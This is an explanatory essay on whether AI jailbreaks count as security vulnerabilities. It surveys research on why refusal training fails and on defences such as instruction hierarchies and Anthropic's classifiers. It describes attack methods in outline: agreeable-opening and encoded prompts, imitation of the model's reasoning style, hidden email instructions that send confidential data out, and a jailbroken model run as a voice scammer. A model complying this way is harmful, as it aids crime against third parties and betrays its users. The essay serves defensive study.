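# Are AI jailbreaks security vulnerabilities or a property of models that follow instructions?

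## What is a jailbreak, and what is a security vulnerability?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that a user writes to get an AI language model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as producing a hateful joke or functional attack code. The model would normally decline the request, but it complies when the wording is right. People disagree about how to classify this. On the instruction-following view, the model did what a user asked, as its developers trained it to do, and nobody broke into anything. On the vulnerability view, an adversary defeated a security control, and the company behind the model should handle this like any other security flaw in its product.

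Whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability affects whether a bug bounty (a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws) pays for it and whether a public registry lists it. The matter reached the US government in June 2026, when an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models for every customer. The company understood that a reported jailbreak lay behind the order, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded at the time in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*.

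### From prompt to product

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. From these numbers, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the list and runs the model again to get the next. Willison (2025) explains in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, that the developer's instructions, the user's message and any accompanying documents all become one sequence of numbers, as do the marks that separate them. In 2023, Willison tested a defence from a popular online course, which put special marks around untrusted text, and got past it without tampering with the marks.

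After its main training on a vast quantity of text, a model is still a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Refusal training applies the same methods to harmful requests, where the good answer is to decline. Both adjust the same weights, the model's internal numbers. Refusing is thus a learned tendency, and the model mostly retains what it learned earlier about the forbidden subject. A guide to jailbreaks on Microsoft's security blog gives the example of instructions for a firebomb, which most generative models contain the knowledge to produce, but which filters and other techniques keep from the user.

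Being better at following instructions may make a model easier to jailbreak. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws. In the team's tests of the Phi-3 family, larger models generally followed users' instructions better. This made them more helpful and, the team suggests, possibly more open to carefully worded malicious instructions.

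Most people never deal with a bare model. They use a product built around one, and a request to such a product typically passes through several stages:

1. The user signs in, and the account settles which features and data the request can reach.
2. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks text, looks at the message and may block it.
3. The application assembles the full prompt. It joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) to the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the new message.
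4. The model generates an answer while another classifier checks the output. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Willison describes, score the answer at every token, so the system can stop it halfway through.
5. If the model has tools, its output may contain a command to search a mailbox, run code or send a message, and the surrounding software carries the command out.
6. Logs go to a monitoring system, where staff or other programs look for signs of abuse.

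Products differ in which of these they have. "Safeguard" covers all the measures on the list that serve to stop misuse, as well as the model's refusal training. A prompt can therefore defeat one safeguard and still fail. For example, the model might start a forbidden answer, but the output classifier cuts it off after a sentence. Microsoft recommends layered safeguards for this reason, and advises builders to assume that any generative model could be jailbroken and to limit the potential damage in advance.

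The stakes also depend more on the product than on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a failure would do much more harm in the second case. One of their operations shows how attackers can exploit the connections between components. The team first used prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions an application had. It then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

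### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, whose owners used it to mean removing the manufacturer's restrictions from their devices. For language models, it covers various methods. Some use a single message, while others shift a conversation gradually over many turns. Some resemble the flattery or pressure that works on people, while others rely on strings of characters with no obvious human meaning. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unblocks only a specific behaviour.

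Definitions of a jailbreak differ on borderline cases. Microsoft defines it as any technique that "can cause the failure of guardrails". Willison limits the term to attacks on "safety filters built into the LLMs themselves" (large language models). Read strictly, his definition would exclude a prompt that gets past a separate classifier. Common usage is broader, and Anthropic presents its external classifiers as a defence against jailbreaks.

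In prompt injection, by contrast, the instructions are hidden in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against that user's interest. Many writers used "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, so Willison (2024), who had coined "prompt injection" about eighteen months earlier, published a post to distinguish them. The name alludes to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes that text as part of the command. By Willison's criterion, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

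Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who gives the instruction and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user gives the instruction and gets what they wanted, and any harm falls on someone else, perhaps the company embarrassed by its model or the victim of a crime. In a prompt injection, an outsider gives the instruction and the user is the victim. For this reason, Willison considered injection by far the more serious in March 2024. Willison thought a jailbreak usually led to a screenshot and some bad publicity, saw real help with a crime as a theoretical worst case, and knew of no example. This judgement was about the models of early 2024 and may not apply to later ones.

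The difference also affects what a filter can catch. A request for a napalm recipe is suspicious whoever types it. But a message telling an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address is ordinary office work if it comes from the mailbox's owner, and theft if it comes from a stranger's email. The wording is the same in both cases, so a detector trained on known jailbreaks may well miss the theft, as Willison warned buyers of security products.

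Still, jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Willison's own definition of prompt injection goes beyond the email case to include a user who types instructions that make a translation app talk like a pirate. Security writers call this direct prompt injection and reserve "indirect" for text that a third party has planted, a distinction that the programming site Real Python explains. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who gets the model to ignore those rules has arguably performed both a jailbreak and a direct injection. A planted email can also contain jailbreak wording.

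Organisations disagree about which term includes the other. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put jailbreaking under prompt injection in its 2025 list for language-model applications, as Real Python notes. The edition that OWASP (2026) released in August still ranks prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the term there includes input from a legitimate user that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Microsoft makes jailbreak the wider term. Its guide describes two basic kinds: the "classic" jailbreak, in which an authorised operator tries to extend their own powers over a system, and indirect prompt injection. The claim that prompt injection, or jailbreaking, is a security vulnerability can therefore mean different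 things depending on whose classification is used.

### What security people mean by a vulnerability

In the example of the website with the careless database command, the weakness is that the program does not keep data separate from commands, a type of flaw found in many products. If an outsider can use this weakness to read other customers' orders on this site, it is a vulnerability, and the text the outsider types to do so is an exploit.

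Whether something has gone wrong depends on the security policy, the rules about what the system must allow and prevent, and for whom. A rule can be implicit, as when the shop's owner has never written down that customers can see only their own orders. Security has traditionally protected confidentiality, integrity and availability. An outsider who reads the orders breaches confidentiality, one who alters the prices breaches integrity, and one who crashes the shop takes away availability.

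There is no single official definition of "vulnerability". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary drawn from its own and other government publications, and the *vulnerability* entry lists eighteen definitions, several of them near-duplicates. The most common wording is a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". This is circular, because the *threat source* entry defines that term as, among other things, the intent and method behind "the intentional exploitation of a vulnerability". Neither entry specifies which outcomes are bad enough to count.

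Other definitions do name an outcome. Some require that the flaw could harm a protected property. NISTIR 7435, a NIST report on scoring vulnerabilities, counts a flaw that "could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Others require only that someone could use the flaw to break the system's rules. RFC 4949, a glossary of internet security terms quoted in InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability* entry, defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness "that could be exploited to violate the system's security policy". Several of the definitions that NIST collects are nearly the same. The one in NIST's incident response guidance is slightly stricter, because it requires that someone be able to use the weakness to access, modify or disrupt a system's normal operations, resulting in a security incident or a policy violation.

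The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long helped researchers and manufacturers deal with newly found flaws, also defines vulnerabilities in terms of policy. Its *Vulnerability* page describes them as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It lists design decisions among the possible causes, alongside software defects, so a product can work as its makers designed it and still have a vulnerability. But the page also describes a vulnerability as a "likely unintended" feature that lets an attacker do things "that wouldn't otherwise be available to them". It is unclear how "likely unintended" applies to a feature the makers knew about all along, and whether "otherwise be available" means available from this product or from anywhere.

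Some of the definitions NIST lists are broader still. One includes any weakness that somebody can exploit or trigger "to produce an adverse effect". Another covers any software error that permits unintended behaviour, without requiring an attacker. It mentions CVE, the public catalogue that assigns ID numbers to known vulnerabilities, as a common way of listing such errors.

For most flaws in most software, the choice between the camps makes no difference, because someone who steals customer records both violates the policy and breaches confidentiality. The choice matters when a flaw lets someone violate a policy without harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a pupil might get round a school's block on games without leaking a secret, changing a record or disrupting the network. Under the wording of NISTIR 7435, it is hard to call the hole in the filter a vulnerability.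 Under RFC 4949 or CERT/CC's definition it is one, provided that the ban on games belongs to the school's *security* policy. A sceptic can deny that it does, and say that the ban is a rule of conduct that software enforces. Switching definitions therefore does not end the dispute, since the policy camp still has to say which rules are security rules.

### Three cases

Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the results of attacks into security impacts, such as stolen data or credentials, and safety impacts, such as hateful or illegal content. The three cases that follow include both kinds of impact.

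In case A, a user coaxes a chatbot into writing something offensive or unethical, such as a page of slurs. The text appears in the user's own chat and involves nobody else's account or data. Other people see it only if the user shows it to them, which is the screenshot problem that Willison describes. Microsoft regards harmful content returned to a single user as an isolated incident with limited harm.

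In case B, a user gets expert help with a serious crime. On the screen this looks much like case A, since one person is reading forbidden text in a chat, but the people at risk are elsewhere and have probably never used the product. How much the help matters depends on how much more the user can do with it than with a search engine or another model. Many writers call this capability gain uplift. In a demonstration of this kind of case, the Microsoft red team jailbroke a leading model so that it accepted a scammer's aim, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk with a target. Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for automated fraud.

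In case C, an employee asks an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarise the day's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions that the employee cannot see, directing the assistant to look up confidential figures and send them to an outside address. The assistant does so. The employee has asked for nothing improper and may not notice for weeks. In a variant that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the hidden text makes the assistant display a link to a malicious site, which might steal data or install malware if the employee clicks. They say the attack works because language models often have trouble telling a system's instructions apart from the data they process.

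## Why do models trained to refuse still comply?

The instruction-following view is that developers add refusals late in training, to a model that has already learned to continue text and do what a prompt asks, so the right prompt can bring back the earlier behaviour.

Pretraining, the model's main training, uses almost every kind of writing, so the model learns to continue almost anything, from insults to chemistry lessons. The later stages, which teach the model to help and to refuse, need far smaller sets of examples, according to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025). When an answer would be both helpful and harmful, these stages have to trade helpfulness against avoiding harm.

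Refusal training makes a model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal when the prompt resembles those in the training examples. No part of the model checks the prompt against a list of forbidden topics first. Everything else in the prompt also affects how likely a refusal is, so a user can sometimes change the wording until a different opening becomes more likely.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

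*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why models trained to refuse still comply: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. It tested each explanation by building attacks based on it. Much of the later research starts from this work.

Competing objectives arise when a prompt sets refusal against behaviour that pretraining or instruction tuning strongly favours. For example, a user can add a harmless-looking request that the answer begin with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because training penalises refusing harmless requests. It then continues with an answer because, in ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening. Wei and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered. On GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening produced forbidden answers to 22% of 32 test requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a plain greeting. Rules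 against using common refusal words produced forbidden answers to 25%, and reversing those rules produced none. With 32 requests, these are differences of only five and eight answers, but both are in the direction the theory predicts.

Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI method behind GPT-4, this quantity rewards answers that human raters prefer. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Both penalties pull the model back towards how it behaved before it was trained to refuse.

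Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn an unusual encoding during pretraining and then follow instructions written in it, even though none of its refusal examples used that encoding. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 34% of the test requests when they were encoded. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it mostly failed to decode them. Wei and colleagues argued from this that larger models would not solve the problem and might worsen it.

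"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. The paper concluded that jailbreaks are "inherent to how models are currently trained", but its evidence about the causes was indirect because the researchers had no access to the models' internals.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. Safety training may include so few examples on a harmful subject that a small change to the prompt, such as adding a string of odd characters, stops the model from refusing.

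### Evidence from inside the models

Since then, researchers have examined the insides of models and found something close to the predicted conflict. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that depends only on where a phrase inviting an answer appears in the prompt, in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They looked at attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another, in two open models of about seven billion weights each. They switched off the heads that mattered most for the jailbreak, one at a time. If the jailbreak then worked more often, they called the head a safety head, and if it worked less often, a continuation head.

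They then amplified the heads' output without changing the prompts. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the jailbreak succeeded on 16% of the requests in one standard test set. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is causal evidence for competing objectives, which is much stronger than inferring them from which prompts work, but it covers one type of jailbreak in two small models.

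A larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed a similar conflict. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines one jailbreak in which a word puzzle led the model to begin giving instructions for a bomb. Internal features that promote grammar and consistency kept the model writing even after it had detected that it should refuse, and it refused only after completing the sentence. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

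*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually. The hypothesis is that safety training didn't cover the combination. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that combined attacks were the most effective.

Newer research separates detecting harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies two directions in a model's internal numbers, meaning patterns that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Strengthening the first makes the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the second tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's assessment of harm. A jailbreak could therefore work by hiding the harm or by preventing a refusal even when the model detects it.

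Studies disagree about which of these happens. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most models it examined, although a bigger drop did not clearly mean a more effective jailbreak. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that attacks suppressed certain attention heads in the early layers, while other safety-related heads in the middle layers stayed active even when the attack succeeded. Both findings can be true, since an overall signal may weaken while some components behind it keep working. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harm and refusal diverge in certain layers of two open models and proposes training that links them. If such training works, the gap between detecting harm and refusing results from how developers trained these models, and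 they can narrow it.

Ball and colleagues also found that very different jailbreaks have related effects on a model's internal activations. They measured the average shift each type causes, then subtracted one type's shift while the model processed another type. Jailbreaks that had previously succeeded then mostly failed. This held even when the shift came from strings of characters that are meaningless to a human reader. Such strings fit the instruction-following view poorly because they contain no instructions, although the model does answer the request that comes with them.

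### One stream of tokens

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's messages, any documents and its own earlier output as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens called role tags separate these parts. Role tags started as a formatting trick. In 2020, people got better answers from GPT-3 by typing the prompt as a dialogue with labelled speakers. ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with tags that software inserts and users cannot write themselves.

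Developers now want the tags to settle who has authority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the intended rule exactly. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool, where "tool" means anything a search or another program returns. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the role in place i. Then:

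Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Each role can narrow the range of responses that the roles above it allow, but an instruction is ignored if it would leave no allowed response. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the user's request is ignored.

This rule complicates the claim that a jailbroken model simply follows instructions. By the developer's standard, a model that gives a user something the developer has forbidden has failed to follow instructions, because it obeyed the user's instruction over one that should have outranked it.

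Nothing in a standard model enforces the ranking, so training has to teach it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models from 2024 had learned it. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory demands, such as answering in English or in French, and put one demand in the system message and the other in the user's message. They ran each pair both ways round, for a total of 1,200 test cases, and a program could check whether each demand was met. They also tried longer, more realistic versions of the prompts and several wordings of the system message.

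| Model | Obeys a lone demand (short prompts) | Obeys the system's demand in a conflict (average of all versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% |

The models could do what the system message asked, but usually did not when the user asked for the opposite. Even when the system message added that the model must always follow its demand, the highest rate of compliance with it was 63.8%, from GPT-4o on short prompts. Social cues worked better than role tags. Geng and colleagues put both demands into the user's message and attributed one to a large majority and the other to a minority. Among GPT-4o mini's answers that met exactly one demand, 77.8% met the majority's, compared with 47.5% that met the system message's in the earlier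 test. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn such cues from pretraining text, where deference to experts and bosses is common and role tags are absent.

All these conflicts concerned formatting. A model that writes in French against the developer's instructions may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, because refusal training has targeted weapon requests directly. The study measures how weakly models ranked instructions in 2024, but it provides little evidence of how often safety refusals fail.

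Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why role tags have so little effect. They wrapped identical snippets of neutral web text in each of the tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal numbers which tag surrounded a token. Because the text didn't vary, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that labelled everything as the user's words, so their style was enough for the probe to classify them as reasoning.

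The same happened with the boundary between user text and tool output, which is the one that matters for injected instructions. In four open models, text that sounded like a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even when the tags marked it as tool output. The tags raised its score as tool output, but never above 20%.

The style of text in a prompt also affected whether models complied. Six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether the requests were plain or used standard jailbreaks. When the user's message included text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. Rewriting the inserted text in another style, while keeping its argument, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues say the leading closed models now mostly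 resist this attack. They think these models have learned to treat text in this style as suspect but still misread the tags.

Role confusion cannot explain every jailbreak, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. It explains attacks that imitate a more trusted role, including many prompt injections. But in a plain jailbreak, the user may speak openly as the user and describe the request misleadingly. A model that read every tag correctly would still have to judge whether to grant that request.

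### How much of this is inherent?

Standard language models receive all text as a single stream of tokens, with no separate channel for trusted instructions. This comes from the architecture, so training on more refusal examples will not change it. But designers can modify the architecture. Guo and colleagues mention a proposal to mark the numerical representation of every token with the speaker's role. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes another method, which finds the attention heads that respond to conflicting instructions and adjusts them. Even this part of the problem is therefore a property of current designs, and not necessarily of every possible language model.

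Developers can't train a model only to refuse, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off between safety and helpfulness in a model they were training to prioritize instructions by rank. Its training exercises included harmless requests that an attacker had rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When the researchers left these exercises out, the model's safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. In 2023, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request under those prompts. Any developer who wants a useful model has to accept some risk that it will comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, though better training can reduce both errors at once.

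Limited training data explains much of the rest, and this weakness clearly depends on how a model is trained. Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat were built from the same pretrained model but differ in their later training. Ball and colleagues list thirteen jailbreaks that worked on between 26% and 97% of requests to Vicuna. On the Llama chat models, all but two of the selected jailbreaks worked on less than 20% of requests. The architecture and pretraining cannot explain this difference, though part of it may come from the system prompts, since each model ran with its own standard one.

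In the cleanest comparison, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini further on conflicts between instructions. The exercises were simple enough for a program to mark, such as never using a certain word whatever the user says, and included no jailbreak requests for dangerous help. The researchers then paid 127 people, with bonuses for success, to attack the original and retrained models on tasks of the same kind. The attackers broke the original on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained model on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. On a separate set of difficult safety conversations, with a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

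That second result bears on mismatched generalisation. Training on banned words and output formats carried over to requests for dangerous help, whereas Wei and colleagues had stressed how poorly refusals carry over to unfamiliar prompts. The retrained model did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

Size does not explain the differences between related models. GPT-4o mini followed the system message more often than GPT-4o did. In Anthropic's own tests, which Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4 without extra safeguards resisted 71% of prompt injections, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74%.

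Jailbreaks are therefore inherent in the sense that some prompts will probably produce the wrong response as long as developers train one set of weights both to help and to refuse, and feed it everything in one stream. Researchers have tried to make this precise with impossibility proofs. But how many prompts succeed, and how hard they are to find, depends on choices that differ from one model to the next. Retraining GPT-5-Mini also left some jailbreaks possible. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the improved version, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed as its training went on.

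## Can jailbreaks be fixed, or only made rarer and more expensive?

Several researchers have tried to prove that no defense can stop every jailbreak. Their results concern whether a successful prompt exists, and provide little information about how long an attacker would need to find it. Tests of real products suggest that developers can make that search much longer, at least for the requests they most want to block.

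### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the bad source has a small weight, α, and the good source has the rest, 1−α. The prompt then changes these weights. A model continues text in the manner of whatever source most plausibly produced it, so a sentence that the bad source would be more likely to write shifts weight towards that source. Suppose that every sentence in the prompt is e^β times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one, where e is about 2.72. After n sentences, the odds of getting the bad source are:

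α/(1−α) · e^(βn)

If α = 0.000001 and β = 1, the odds of bad behavior start at one to a million, and each sentence in the prompt multiplies them by 2.72. They are 0.44 after 13 sentences and 1.2 after 14, when the model becomes slightly more likely to behave badly than well. After 20 sentences they are almost 500 to one. If further training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more sentences, because the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt.

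Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. In their model, two other common defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer puts standing instructions before the conversation, the prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates many answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt must grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. With β = 1, the attacker needs about five extra sentences when the system chooses the best of 100 answers.

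The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They trained a copy to show an unwanted trait, such as being disagreeable, and fed the copy's sentences to the original as a prompt. The original started to behave the same way after about three sentences. They estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, so each sentence had far more effect than in the example above. The chat model's β was about five times as large as that of the version that had only been pretrained. Training on human preferences may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though Wolf and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

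All of this depends on strong assumptions. The bad source must keep some weight and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. If the difference fades, the growth may no longer be exponential. The argument also assumes that nothing outside the model checks the conversation. "Bad behaviour" is measured only on the next sentence, which is a low bar compared with producing pages of accurate technical instructions.

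The proof also constructs its prompt by drawing sentences from the bad source, which a real attacker cannot isolate. Someone with an open model can approximate that source by training a copy of the model, as the researchers did, but someone attacking a closed product has to search for a prompt that works. The formula gives the length of such a prompt, not the number of attempts needed to find it.

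### Filters and what they cannot decide

A filter around the model is meant to catch what training misses. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. It begins with filters that block malware, which have to work out what a program would do if somebody ran it. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that this problem is undecidable, meaning that if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can correctly tell the two groups apart in every case.

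Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which handle texts of limited length on computers with limited memory. The same theorem would apply to antivirus software, which people still find useful.

Their other impossibility result does cover texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that reads only the model's answers, when the user may have told the model to write them in a reversible code. For any harmless text and any forbidden one, there is a code that turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. A filter without the code therefore cannot rule out that a harmless-looking answer is a forbidden text in disguise, so it would have to block every answer to block everything that might be forbidden. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, which real models often cannot. It also leaves out filters that read the user's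 message alongside the answer, which may be able to detect the code.

Even a perfect filter would not stop a user from asking for harmless pieces of a harmful answer in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues say developers should treat this as a computer security problem, since security practitioners are used to managing problems they cannot solve, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

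Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, makes the broadest claim. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. The article appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It treats a system's guardrails as a checker, a program that verifies proofs of statements about prompts. The argument runs as follows:

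1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints this forbidden prompt is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of some prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
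3. This program would be short. Only the number n inside it grows, and writing down a number takes few bits: about 20 for a million.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then have printed a prompt that no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. A developer could in principle test every prompt within that length, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

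The step from the theorem to this conclusion is the weak point. The checker cannot verify the length of the shortest program that could print the prompt, but that is a different question from whether the prompt is forbidden, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocked everything, for example, would stop every jailbreak. The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about *useful* filters, where it is supported by Vassilev's other argument that people can express the same harmful request in endless ways and that filters built from a finite set of rules struggle with ambiguous language.

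Vassilev also points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding jailbreaks. In NIST's announcement of the article, he recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when a jailbreak succeeds. The aim is "a state where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

Every account has a password that opens it, but nobody considers passwords broken for that reason, because guessing a good one takes too long. We can judge jailbreaks the same way, but no theorem gives the time needed to find one, so researchers have to measure it.

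### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed measurements of one defence. The defence starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the system should allow and block. For example, the system should explain school chemistry but not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes large numbers of requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on the results, one to check what the user writes and one to check the answer as the model produces it. To cover a new threat, they edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

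They tested the system on thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts that asked for help with chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase is small enough to be chance, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

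Sharma and colleagues also report a much longer test with people, on an early prototype. They invited 405 outsiders to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and no single jailbreak got all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial product useless. The 0.38-point figure is for different classifiers, which did not go through this test.

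On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. This rate was low probably because the testers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Refusal training reduced it only to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

The company then opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it.

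Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They learned at once from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated them.

Willison objected to the goal of the earlier bounty programme, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The programme paid testers by how many questions they got answered, but its headline result covers only universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and cannot check the answers. That reasoning makes sense for weapons, but it does not apply to harms that require only one answer.

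Further tests found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer. Glukhov and colleagues had described the second weakness in theory, where a filter checks an encoded answer without the means to decode it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

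This worked better but took half as much compute again to run, so they split the job into two stages. A lightweight classifier screened all traffic, and a more accurate one checked only what the first had flagged. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses internal numbers the model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

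Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
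| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier (final version) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

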